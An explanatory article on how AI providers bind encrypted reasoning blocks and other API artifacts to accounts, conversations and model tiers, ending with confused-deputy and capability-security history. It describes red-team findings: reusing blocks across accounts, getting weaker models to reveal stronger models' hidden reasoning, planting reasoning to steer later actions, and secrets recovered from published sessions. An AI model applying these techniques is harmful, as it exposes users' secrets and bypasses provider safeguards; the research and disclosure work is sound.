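# Binding authority over AI model artifacts when stronger and weaker models share infrastructure

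## Model tiers and the artifacts that pass between them

An AI provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually sells several language models through one application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the provider's servers. Each request specifies a model and includes the conversation so far, along with any files or tools the model may use. The format is much the same for every model, so a developer can send one turn of a conversation to an expensive model and the next to a cheap one.

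While serving these requests, the provider's servers issue *artifacts*, which are items that a later request can present, such as encrypted records of a model's reasoning, identifiers of stored conversations, or tokens that prove a right of access. An artifact carries *authority* if presenting it lets a party cause effects it otherwise couldn't, either directly or through another program. Every request has a *principal*, the party on whose behalf it arrives and whose permissions should determine what happens.

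Problems arise when a service accepts an artifact because it is genuine, without checking whether the principal may use it in that conversation and with that model. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green documented that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted encrypted reasoning from one account in a session running under another. The problem is more serious when a service's models have different safeguards, because reasoning from a strictly guarded model may then enter the input of a loosely guarded one.

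### Capability tiers and safeguard tiers

Providers usually offer several models because of cost. Large models answer hard questions better, but they are slow and expensive, and many customer requests are easy. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work that needs reasoning, GPT-6.1 Terra where cost matters more, and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost and delay. A model's capability tier is its place in such a range, ranked by what it can do. Offering the whole range through one interface lets customers move work between tiers without rewriting their software, and lets the provider move a request between tiers itself.

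A safeguard tier ranks a model by the restrictions placed on it. Safeguard tiers and capability tiers often coincide, since providers tend to put the heaviest restrictions on their strongest models. Anthropic's release of June 9, 2026 was an unusually clear exception, with one capability tier and at least two safeguard tiers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said that both are the same underlying model. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's page for developers, also lists the same specifications for both.

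A set of classifiers separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check traffic for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's outputs. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers in place of Fable 5. This switch is called *fallback*. Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. It also said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously enough that they caught some harmless requests.

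It is tempting to picture safeguard tiers as a ladder with the public at the bottom and trusted partners at the top. Anthropic's own plans don't fit that picture. Partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending critical software, get the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A planned program for biologists offers it with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Neither group has strictly more access than the other, so a rule such as "pass reasoning only to models at the same level or higher" has no answer for a conversation that moves between them. (The developer page is blunter than the launch announcement and describes Mythos 5 simply as lacking the classifiers. The announcement has the safeguards lifted "in some areas", which fits the two programs better.)

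Fallback works slightly differently on the API than in Anthropic's own applications. A declined request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with the policy area that triggered it, and the developer decides whether to have another model try. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three models, which are tried in order. Each named model must be on the declining model's list of permitted targets. In its documentation for Inspect, a tool for testing models, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target for Fable 5 in the period after launch. Only a classifier's decision triggers fallback, not an overloaded server. The response names the model that wrote it and marks where one model's output ends and another's begins.

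Anthropic did not originally plan to provide that visibility in every area. According to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit the model's effectiveness on them without telling the user. After an outcry, described by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic apologized and changed this to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. A customer who cannot tell which safeguards applied to an answer also cannot tell which tier a piece of the conversation came from, which matters once that piece is used elsewhere.

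Anthropic sets each model's safeguards to match its capability, and a flagged request may be declined or sent to a less capable model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can take over high-risk requests because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. The arrangement therefore assumes that the weaker model can have lighter safeguards because its ability limits the harm it could do.

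If a stronger model works out the hard part of a problem in its hidden reasoning, and the service places that reasoning in a weaker model's input, the weaker model no longer has to work out that part itself. The provider chose the weaker model's safeguards on the assumption that it would have to. This is the main reason artifacts matter to model tiers, and Anthropic evidently takes it seriously. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page about changes to its API, lists restrictions on moving sessions or reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards among the existing measures against distillation. The page gives no figure for how much a weaker model gains from a stronger model's reasoning, and the gain presumably varies a great deal with the task.

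### Who carries the conversation

A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so each new input must include everything the model needs to take into account, including the conversation so far. Either the service stores the conversation and adds it to each input, or the client (the customer's software) keeps it and sends it all back with each request. A service that relies on the client in this way is *stateless*.

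OpenAI's main interface works in both modes. By default it stores each response for at least 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, and the client continues the conversation by sending a short identifier with the new message. A developer can also turn storage off, in which case the client has to resend the history itself. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention arrangement, the service treats storage as off even when a request tries to turn it on. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses once it has processed a request. A hospital or a bank might well insist on that, and any customer with this arrangement has to resend the history to continue a conversation.

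Statelessness describes where a request's context comes from and doesn't guarantee privacy. Developers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 send the history back with each request, yet Anthropic requires all traffic to both models to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it offers neither model under zero data retention. Anthropic also keeps small pieces of state. After a conversation has fallen back to another model, it records for about an hour which model answered, so that the next turn can go straight to that model. The record contains a hash of the conversation's opening (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and the model's name, and it applies only within the customer's organization.

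A client that holds the conversation history can also edit it. Developers may have good reasons to shorten long histories to save money, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Editing plain messages is mostly harmless, because developers are entitled to give a model they are paying for any text they like. Editing a model's reasoning is different, because providers take steps to keep customers from seeing it, let alone changing it.

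### Why reasoning goes back to the client, and why it goes back encrypted

Current models work through a problem in words before they answer. They restate the question, try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. Providers hide this text. Claude models return it in a *reasoning block* (Anthropic calls it a "thinking block") whose readable part is either a summary or empty. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original text, and customers pay for the full reasoning even when they can't see it.

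Hiding a strong model's reasoning serves both commercial and safety interests, because the reasoning is good training material for anyone who wants to copy the model. Anthropic describes industrial-scale copying campaigns run through thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the copies can inherit a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Reasoning can also contain private information that never appears in the visible answer. Encryption keeps that information from being exposed if a customer shares or leaks a transcript.

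The service sends the reasoning to the client because of how models use tools. When a model calls a tool, such as a search or a program that edits a file, it stops partway through its response and waits. The client runs the tool and sends the result in a new request, and the model continues from where it stopped. To do that properly, it needs the reasoning that led to the call. A stateless service doesn't keep that reasoning between requests, so the client has to send it back. Anthropic therefore requires developers to return reasoning blocks, complete and unmodified, while a tool call is in progress, and recommends returning them in later turns as well. Developers can drop them, but the model may then have to redo the work, at the customer's expense.

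OpenAI reached much the same design. In stateless mode, its API returns encrypted reasoning by default, which OpenAI says lets the model build on earlier reasoning that the customer can't read. The service then decides whether a given model can use that reasoning, and allows reuse only within a model family. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, Sol, Terra and Luna can use one another's reasoning although they are in different capability tiers.

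The client holds a block that it cannot read and must not change. When the client sends the block back, the service decrypts it and puts the contents into the model's input, without using any summary shown to the user. If Anthropic returned the block with an empty readable field, the service ignores any text the client adds there. The block can therefore influence the next answer only through contents that nobody outside the provider can inspect.

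### What a valid block proves

The technique for keeping something both secret and unaltered while a stranger carries it is *authenticated encryption with associated data*. It needs a secret key, which in this case only the provider holds. Encryption takes four inputs and gives two outputs:

Encrypt(key, nonce, associated data, plaintext) → (ciphertext, tag)

The plaintext is the model's reasoning. The nonce is a number that the provider never uses twice with the same key, so that two identical pieces of reasoning don't produce identical ciphertexts. The ciphertext is the scrambled reasoning. The tag is a short check value that depends on everything else. To reverse the process, the provider runs:

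Decrypt(key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext, tag) → plaintext, or rejection

If even one bit of the ciphertext, the nonce or the associated data changes, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. Someone without the key could try to guess a new tag, but each blind guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

The associated data is information that the scheme authenticates but does not hide, such as an account number or the name of a model. It need not travel inside the block if both sides of the operation can supply it. The scheme hides only the plaintext, and the ciphertext's length still reveals roughly how long the reasoning was.

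Green inferred from the outside that both providers build their blocks around a ciphertext of this type. Altering any of the protected data produced an error, and the length of the nonces in Anthropic's blocks suggested one of two standard schemes. If this is right, Anthropic's name for the field, "signature", is slightly misleading. Anyone can verify a digital signature with the public key, but checking an authentication tag requires the secret key. The provider both issues the blocks and receives them back, so it doesn't need public verification.

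A valid tag gives the provider good grounds to conclude that the block came from a system that holds the key (origin) and that nobody has changed it since (integrity). Anthropic likewise describes the purpose of its field as verifying that Claude generated the block. The tag doesn't show who is presenting the block. If account A receives a block and account B sends it in, the bits are the same, so the tag is still valid. Without further checks, an encrypted block therefore behaves like a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever presents it.

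A provider can use associated data to prevent one account from using a block issued to another. The server includes the account number in the associated data when it issues a block. When a client sends the block back, the server tries to decrypt it using the account number from the client's login credentials. If account B presents a block issued to account A, the numbers differ and decryption fails. The server must not read the number from the block itself, because a copied block still contains the original account number and would pass the check. The server can also tie a block to a conversation by including a fingerprint of the earlier messages in the associated data. *Context binding* means making an artifact valid only where it belongs, by this or any other method.

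The server needs a trustworthy record of which model wrote each block of reasoning, and a rule for which other models may read that model's work. If only the model that wrote a block could read it, every change of model would discard the reasoning, including harmless changes that customers rely on. Cryptography can protect the record, but somebody has to choose the rule, and nothing in the encryption will show whether it is a bad one.

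Accepting each block only once would not work, because in a stateless conversation the client resends the same block at every turn. The tag is the same whether the reuse is legitimate or not. Legitimate and illegitimate uses differ in who makes the request, which messages precede the block, and which model receives it.

### What each artifact lets its holder do

Reasoning blocks are the best-studied artifact on these services, but a request can use several others. These artifacts differ considerably in what a careless check would expose.

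Compaction items resemble reasoning blocks most closely. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that it fits into the model's input. OpenAI's service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning with a single encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One item can therefore stand in for hours of work. When compaction runs automatically, OpenAI also saves in the item the declarations of tools that the developer added during the conversation, and the model can call those tools again once the item comes back.

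Tools that run on somebody else's server are a sensible exception. For these, the item keeps only a label showing which tool the conversation was using, and the developer has to supply the server's address and credentials again with the next request. Permission to use the tool therefore has to come from the request, and anyone who obtained the item would learn nothing they could use to log in to the server.

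The identifier of a stored response or conversation only points to a record on the provider's servers, whereas an encrypted block carries the content itself. When a request names a stored conversation, the service places that conversation's items before the new input, as described in OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, a technical reference for one of its connection types. A request can likewise use a file handle to include an uploaded document. A stranger who learns such an identifier can benefit from it only if the server doesn't check that the account making the request owns the record. With that check in place, the identifier can appear in a log file without much harm. Conversations and files stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them or, for files, until an expiry date the customer has set.

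The client never receives a cache entry. Processing a prompt produces a large body of intermediate results, which the service may keep so that a later prompt with the same opening costs less. OpenAI stores these results in encrypted form for at most 24 hours, on the machines that do the computing. A client can use an entry just by sending a matching opening, so the lookup has to keep customers separate. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a page about the costs of switching models, each model has its own cache, so a conversation that changes model has to build a new one.

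Access tokens are the most familiar artifact, and their formats vary. The key a developer uses to access the API is a bearer token, as are many of the credentials a model's tools use on other services.

Finally, trusted-access entitlements determine which safeguards apply to a customer. OpenAI runs two restricted programs for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, alongside its standard access. A request may name one of these programs, but that doesn't grant access to it. The service compares the model's cybersecurity tier with the access that the organization and project have, and returns an error if the request needs access they lack. If a request names no program, a blue-tier model normally falls back to standard access for customers without authorization, while a red-tier model always requires authorization. OpenAI keeps the entitlement in its own records and looks it up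 for each request, so customers hold nothing they could copy or lose. In stateless mode, however, the reasoning that a model produces under that entitlement does leave OpenAI's servers, in the same kind of block as any other reasoning.

| Artifact | Who issues it | Who accepts it | What it lets the holder cause | What a check would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block | The model's service, with each response | The service, for any model that may read the block | Puts hidden reasoning into a model's input, where it shapes the answer | Origin and integrity, the account, the preceding conversation, the model that wrote it and the model about to read it |
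| Encrypted compaction item | The service, when it shortens a conversation | The same service, on a later request | Restores the earlier context, including reasoning and some tool declarations | Everything a reasoning block needs, and whether the account may still use the restored tools |
| Stored-response or conversation identifier | The service, when it stores a response or opens a conversation | The service that holds the record | Adds the stored history to a new request | Who owns the record, whether it still exists, and whether the requested model may use all of it |
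| Cache entry | The service, while it processes a prompt | The machines that run the same model | Makes a prompt with the same opening cheaper and faster | An exact match of the opening, the model, the customer boundary and the entry's age |
| File handle | The service, on upload | Models and tools that take files as input | Puts the file's contents in front of a model or tool | Who owns the file, and whether this request's principal may read it |
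| Access token | The provider, or the operator of a connected tool | The API, or the tool's server | Any operation that the token permits, in the name of its account | Validity and expiry, the intended recipient, the permitted operations and the party behind the request |
| Trusted-access entitlement | The provider, after approving a customer | The service, when it decides which safeguards apply | Answers that standard safeguards would have blocked | The current standing of the organization and project, the model's tier and the policy area |

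Several checks in the column are demanding because their results can change over time. An account can lose its approval or fall under suspicion after the service has issued a block to it. A tag computed when the block was issued won't reflect that change, so the server has to consult a current record when the block comes back. With stored identifiers, the provider can also delete the record behind them. Only the customer can delete an encrypted block from their own disk, so the provider can only refuse to honor it.

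Anthropic's fallback credit shows that tight binding is feasible without storing anything. When a classifier declines a request, the response can include a small token. If the developer sends the token with a retry on another model, Anthropic refunds the cost of building a second cache. The token works only for the organization and workspace that received the refusal, only with a request whose prompt matches the declined one (apart from one permitted continuation), only on a permitted fallback model, and only for five minutes. On clouds that have no workspaces, Anthropic binds it to the caller's identity on that cloud. These terms are strict even though the credit is worth only a fraction of a bill. Because Anthropic stores nothing, the API offers no way to revoke an issued token, so Anthropic relies on the five-minute limit instead.

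## How encrypted reasoning passed between models in 2026

In May 2026, Matthew Green got an error message about a signature in a reasoning block while connecting an AI agent to Claude. Green wondered why a provider would protect a model's reasoning this way, and spent a weekend sending blocks back to the API in places where they didn't belong. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes the results.

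Anthropic's and OpenAI's services both accepted unaltered blocks that came from other accounts, were out of order, or came from other sessions. OpenAI's service also accepted one model's blocks in a request to another model. For Anthropic's service, Green reported only that "The Claudes got fussy", without saying which Claude models were involved.

A service might accept a block even if the model never uses it, so Green looked for signs that models were reading the contents. Usually there were none. But in one test, a model reasoned about a social security number under one account, and the number later appeared in the output of a session under another account, where nobody had mentioned it. That is good evidence that the second model read the block. Green had much less success extracting information that a model had been instructed not to reveal. Models mostly kept following those instructions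 even when their reasoning was passed to a new session. Green suspected that a determined attacker could do better, but couldn't prove it.

Green inferred that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers' reasoning. A block from one account decrypted in a request from another, which would not have happened if the server had chosen the key by the requesting account. A server that held many keys and picked one using a label inside the block would also have decrypted it, so the experiment doesn't show how many keys there were. Green pointed out that a global key also matters to customers with zero data retention, because the same rarely changed key protects their blocks and everyone else's.

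Green found a second leak that better key management would not fix. The length of a model's reasoning can depend on the secret it is reasoning about, and an observer can estimate that length from the size of the encrypted block, the reported token count or the delay before the answer.

Green reported both problems through the companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the results, and Green's scripts reached the company too late to change that. Anthropic said neither finding had security implications, but that it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's response was reasonable on the evidence so far, but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before somebody found a harmful use for them.

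### Three kinds of compatibility

By early July, a group of researchers based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, had found several. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) extended Green's tests to Google's Gemini models and distinguished three properties that a service's reasoning blocks can have.

With *cross-session compatibility*, a customer can reuse a block in a different conversation or at a different point in the same one. This makes it easy to shorten or edit a long history, but it also lets someone insert genuine reasoning into a fabricated conversation. With *cross-user compatibility*, one customer can use a block issued to another, so anyone who finds a block in a published transcript can submit it. With *cross-model compatibility*, one model can use reasoning that another model wrote.

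The researchers could see why a provider might want blocks to work across models, but it was unclear to them why the providers had not put a user or conversation identifier inside the encrypted envelope. They went on to propose this as a defense.

Their main finding was that, at all three providers, a customer could get a less safeguarded model to disclose a stronger model's hidden reasoning. The provider's own servers decrypted the reasoning block for whoever sent it, so the customer did not have to break the encryption. This makes the service a *confused deputy*, a program that a less privileged party leads into misusing its authority. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but that training did not stop another model from revealing it.

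Panfilov and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which an outsider planted reasoning that influenced a stronger model's later actions without leaving a trace in the visible conversation. People who continue a session shared by someone else are the most exposed. The paper gives two demonstrations and no success rate, so it shows that planted reasoning can work but not how often.

The researchers tested six models from each provider to see which could use one another's reasoning. They counted a pair as compatible only if the receiving model interacted with the reasoning, which is a stricter test than checking whether the service accepted the block.

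| Provider | Compatibility between models in July 2026 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each Claude model could use reasoning from the others | Only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's reasoning |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna could use one another's reasoning and that of older models | The older models could not use reasoning from the GPT-5.6 series |
| Google | Each Gemini model could use reasoning from the others | None |

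These results are narrower than the paper's abstract, which describes the blocks as fully interchangeable between a provider's models. The most interesting exception is Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. It was the only Claude model in the test whose reasoning other models could not use, so Anthropic's service was evidently able to restrict reuse by model in July. The restriction kept Fable 5's reasoning from models with lighter safeguards, but Fable 5 could still use reasoning from the other Claude models.

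In May, Green found that Claude models did not readily accept one another's blocks. By July, they accepted them freely, except for those from Fable 5. Neither publication explains the difference.

### What the hidden reasoning was worth

Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues to show how much reasoning helps someone copy a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model on reconstructions of a stronger model's reasoning. The small model scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. The reconstructions were guesses based on visible outputs and summaries, so the real reasoning would presumably help more.

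Exposed reasoning is also a safety concern. Providers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers, but they are wary of training the reasoning the same way, because a model might learn to disguise its thinking and monitors would lose a useful warning sign. A model can therefore consider something dangerous in private and still give a harmless reply. This approach is sensible as long as the reasoning stays private. In one case in the paper, the recovered reasoning contained harmful details that the visible answer left out. The example is fairly mild, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

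All of this depends on the recovered text being what the stronger model actually wrote. The researchers had no originals to compare it with, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 competitive programming problems and noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported for each. They then recovered the reasoning and passed it back as input to the model that had produced it, so that the same model's system counted the tokens both times. (Models divide text into tokens differently, so counts from two models wouldn't be comparable.)

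According to Panfilov and colleagues' summary on the website of Snyk, a security company involved in the research, the median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. The recovered texts were also about five times as long as the summaries customers normally see.

A matching length rules out a summary or large omissions, since either would have changed the token count. But the weaker model, which produced the recovered text, could have reworded a passage or invented a detail without changing the length much. The check also relies on the API's reported counts being exact, which the researchers assumed because providers bill by them. They acknowledge that they could not verify every token. Only the providers could decrypt the blocks and compare the two texts word for word.

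If the recovered texts are accurate, some of the official summaries are misleading. In one example, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working through a geometry problem from a mathematics competition step by step, but in the recovered reasoning the model began by recognizing the problem and giving the correct answer. Panfilov and colleagues report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no count. For customers who can't read the reasoning, the summary is usually their only account of how the model got to its answer.

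### Secrets in published sessions

Developers often publish records of their AI agents' work so that others can study or reproduce it. These records may still contain the encrypted reasoning blocks, which look like meaningless strings of characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected records of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the contents of 315,320 reasoning blocks. They then used a language model to search those contents for private information.

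At least one leak appeared in 1,028 blocks (0.3% of the total), which came from 328 sessions (4.9%). The session figure matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a record, since one leaked password is enough to cause trouble and a long session can contain many blocks. The researchers counted 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

Some of the personal data was fictional, because several of the sessions were benchmark runs, in which researchers give an agent an invented person's name, passport and payment card to see how it handles a task. The data found in real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

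These numbers overstate how much the encrypted blocks added to what was already public. Of the 704 private items that the researchers recovered from the reasoning in genuine users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the same session, where anyone could have read them. The other 64, about 9%, appeared only in the reasoning. The researchers suggest that some came from the model's memory of earlier work, and that users had deleted others from the visible text before publishing it.

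Those 64 items are the most worrying and also the hardest to confirm. When a recovered password matches one in the visible conversation, that is evidence that the recovery worked. A password that the weaker model made up would have no match, and would look just like a secret that existed only in the hidden reasoning. The close match in lengths makes large-scale invention unlikely, but it doesn't confirm any particular string of characters. The researchers responsibly deleted the secrets as soon as the automated labeling and counting were complete, so nobody can go back and check them.

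One frequent cause of leaks was a user asking the agent to remove private information from a session or a set of files before publication. The agent would list each item it needed to remove in its hidden reasoning. The visible files ended up clean, but the encrypted block attached to the session contained a list of everything the user had wanted to hide.

Users couldn't find this out because they couldn't read the blocks. The researchers advise users to remove all reasoning blocks before sharing a session, and to treat any secret an agent reasoned about in an already published session as exposed. The researchers expect private records to contain more sensitive material than public ones, which seems likely, but they had no private records to examine.

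The survey also complicates the case for encrypting reasoning, because encryption hides from users both their own data and any instructions a stranger has planted. Panfilov and colleagues see evidence for and against encryption. They suggest that providers could delete the reasoning after each turn or stop encrypting it for older models. Older models' reasoning has less commercial value, and leaving it unencrypted would let many more people examine how these systems work.

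### Disclosure and the providers' response

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues reported their methods and preliminary results to the affected providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. Every provider acknowledged the report, a warmer response than Green had received in May. The paper describes that earlier episode slightly inaccurately, attributing the reply about seeing no security implications to the providers generally, whereas Green had attributed it to Anthropic alone.

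The researchers state that their method no longer worked by August 2026, because of changes the providers made after the disclosure. In a summary on Snyk's website, they write that the providers had largely fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by tying each one to its conversation and to the model that wrote it. Outside tests that show a known method has stopped working can't show that every related method has too.

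Other people were also trying to extract hidden reasoning. On September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported a campaign whose earliest observed activity was in the first week of July, after Green's post and before the August fixes. The operators manipulated interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The dates alone don't show whether they had learned anything from Green.

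Anthropic's position has changed since May. Its help page on preserved thinking now says that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for new checks on reasoning blocks. The page also says that limiting blocks to the account that created them helps protect private information in leaked transcripts. Green had recommended much the same protection.

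In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that extracted reasoning tokens fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The two ranges are equivalent, so the second doesn't independently support the first. Anthropic called the evidence early, and a company can presumably count only the extraction it detects.

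Stricter checks on where a block can be used do not stop a model from disclosing the block's contents. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, and that it may disclose anything it can read. Even a block that works only in its original conversation is therefore what they call "semi-hidden".

OpenAI's later tests suggest that this was a practical risk. In November, the company published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes defenses that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any that Panfilov and colleagues had tested. Against GPT-6.2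 Astra, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. OpenAI chose the attacks for this test, so attackers who adapt to the new defenses could succeed more often.

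## The confused deputy and capability-based security

The term *confused deputy* comes from an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler overwrote the company's billing records, although no permission check malfunctioned and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Norm Hardy, who told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), called it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

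### How a compiler overwrote the billing file

The compiler was a file called FORT in a system directory called SYSX, so its full name was (SYSX)FORT. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler wrote to that file with the user's permissions.

Tymshare's programmers later wanted statistics on which features of the language people used. They changed the compiler to record these in (SYSX)STAT, a file name they hard-coded. The compiler needed its own permission to write there, so they gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory that held the program.

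SYSX also contained the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a home files license and the file was in the compiler's home directory. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

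A more careful check of the compiler's identity would have made no difference, because the program asking to open the file really was (SYSX)FORT and had the license. The decision should have depended on whose purpose the compiler was serving when it opened this file, but the request contained no information about that. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the operating system never checked the user's rights.

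Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. It could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers had written this code before anyone chose the name SYSX, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe, without changing, when they gave the compiler the license.

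Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the license, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", in Hardy's phrase. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority alone, and a request for BILL would fail. But some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority, and some kinds had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and had fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

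*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper about authority in distributed systems and AI agents, reduces the story to four conditions. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) the right to perform operation r on object o. A confused deputy exists when:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the right;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request; and
4. D performs r on o as a consequence of that request.

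In Hardy's story, o is the billing file and r is writing. The definition doesn't depend on files or operating systems, so it can also describe AI services. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses nearly the same conditions for AI agents. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. The employee has logged in correctly, but the agent then wrongly uses its own permissions instead of the employee's.

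### Joining the name to the permission

Permissions in a computer system can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. A system with *access-control lists* stores the columns. Each file has a list of who may use it and how. A capability system stores the rows, so each program has a list of what it may use.

The word "capability" dates from 1966. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's 1984 history of such systems, credits it to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who were designing an operating system that could run many people's programs at once. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or execute it. A program referred to an object by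 giving the position of its capability in the list, so it had no way to refer to an object that wasn't on the list.

Capabilities would have protected the billing file. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file, which the compiler would use to write its debugging output. A user without the right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so could not get the compiler to overwrite it just by giving its name.

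*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) separates two properties that this solution combines. One is the absence of *ambient authority*, which the paper defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares ambient authority to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone recognized as worthy. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it gives only a name, and the system grants or refuses the request according to who is running the program. A program in such a system can't identify which of its permissions it is using, so it can't reserve one for a particular purpose.

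Removing ambient authority makes safe deputies possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the compiler held two keys, one for its own files and one from the user, it could use each for its proper purpose. But a careless programmer might have it try every key until one opened the file, and the billing records would be lost again.

The other property, which Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority", also prevents that mistake. If the only way to refer to an object is to present the right to use it, anyone who asks a deputy to act on the object has already supplied the permission. An access-control list can't work this way because it belongs to the file and refers to users, so users need a separate way to refer to the file, usually its name. The deputy then receives the name and the permission by different routes and may combine a name from one party with a permission from another.

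Miller and colleagues advocated capability systems. The USENIX Security conference rejected their paper, according to Miller's (2003) mailing-list post *Notice of New Thread*. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which developed the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so his report that such systems were smaller than competing ones deserves some caution. But the argument about names and permissions doesn't depend on either party's credibility, because anyone can check it against the compiler example.

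### Confinement and revocation

Critics have long objected that capabilities don't allow *confinement*, which means keeping a right from spreading, or *revocation*. If any holder can pass a capability on, the system apparently can't stop it from reaching the wrong program. They also argue that if holding a capability is enough to use it, nobody can take the access back later.

Boebert made an influential version of the confinement objection in 1984. Suppose a program with access to secrets may read less secret files but may not write to them, since it could leak secrets that way. A less trusted program has a capability to write to one of those files, and stores a copy of that capability where the first program can read it. The first program reads the copy and can then leak secrets by writing them to the file.

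Miller and colleagues answer that Boebert's argument works only if programs can send capabilities anywhere they can send data. Most capability systems separate the two. The operating system tracks which items in memory are capabilities and uses separate permissions for moving them, so the first program could read the file's data without picking up the capability. Programs in these systems can also pass capabilities only over connections they already have. For Alice to give Bob access to a file, she needs access to the file and a connection to Bob. A capability cannot reach Bob unless a chain of connections leads to him.

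To be able to revoke Bob's access to a file, Alice gives him a capability for a small forwarding program instead of one for the file itself. The forwarder passes his requests on to the file, but Alice keeps control of it and can switch it off. Bob then still has his capability, but neither it nor any copies he has given to others provide access to the file. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that supposed proofs that capability systems can't revoke access rest on a narrow assumption, that systems control access only by rearranging who holds which rights. This assumption leaves out forwarders, which control access by running code.

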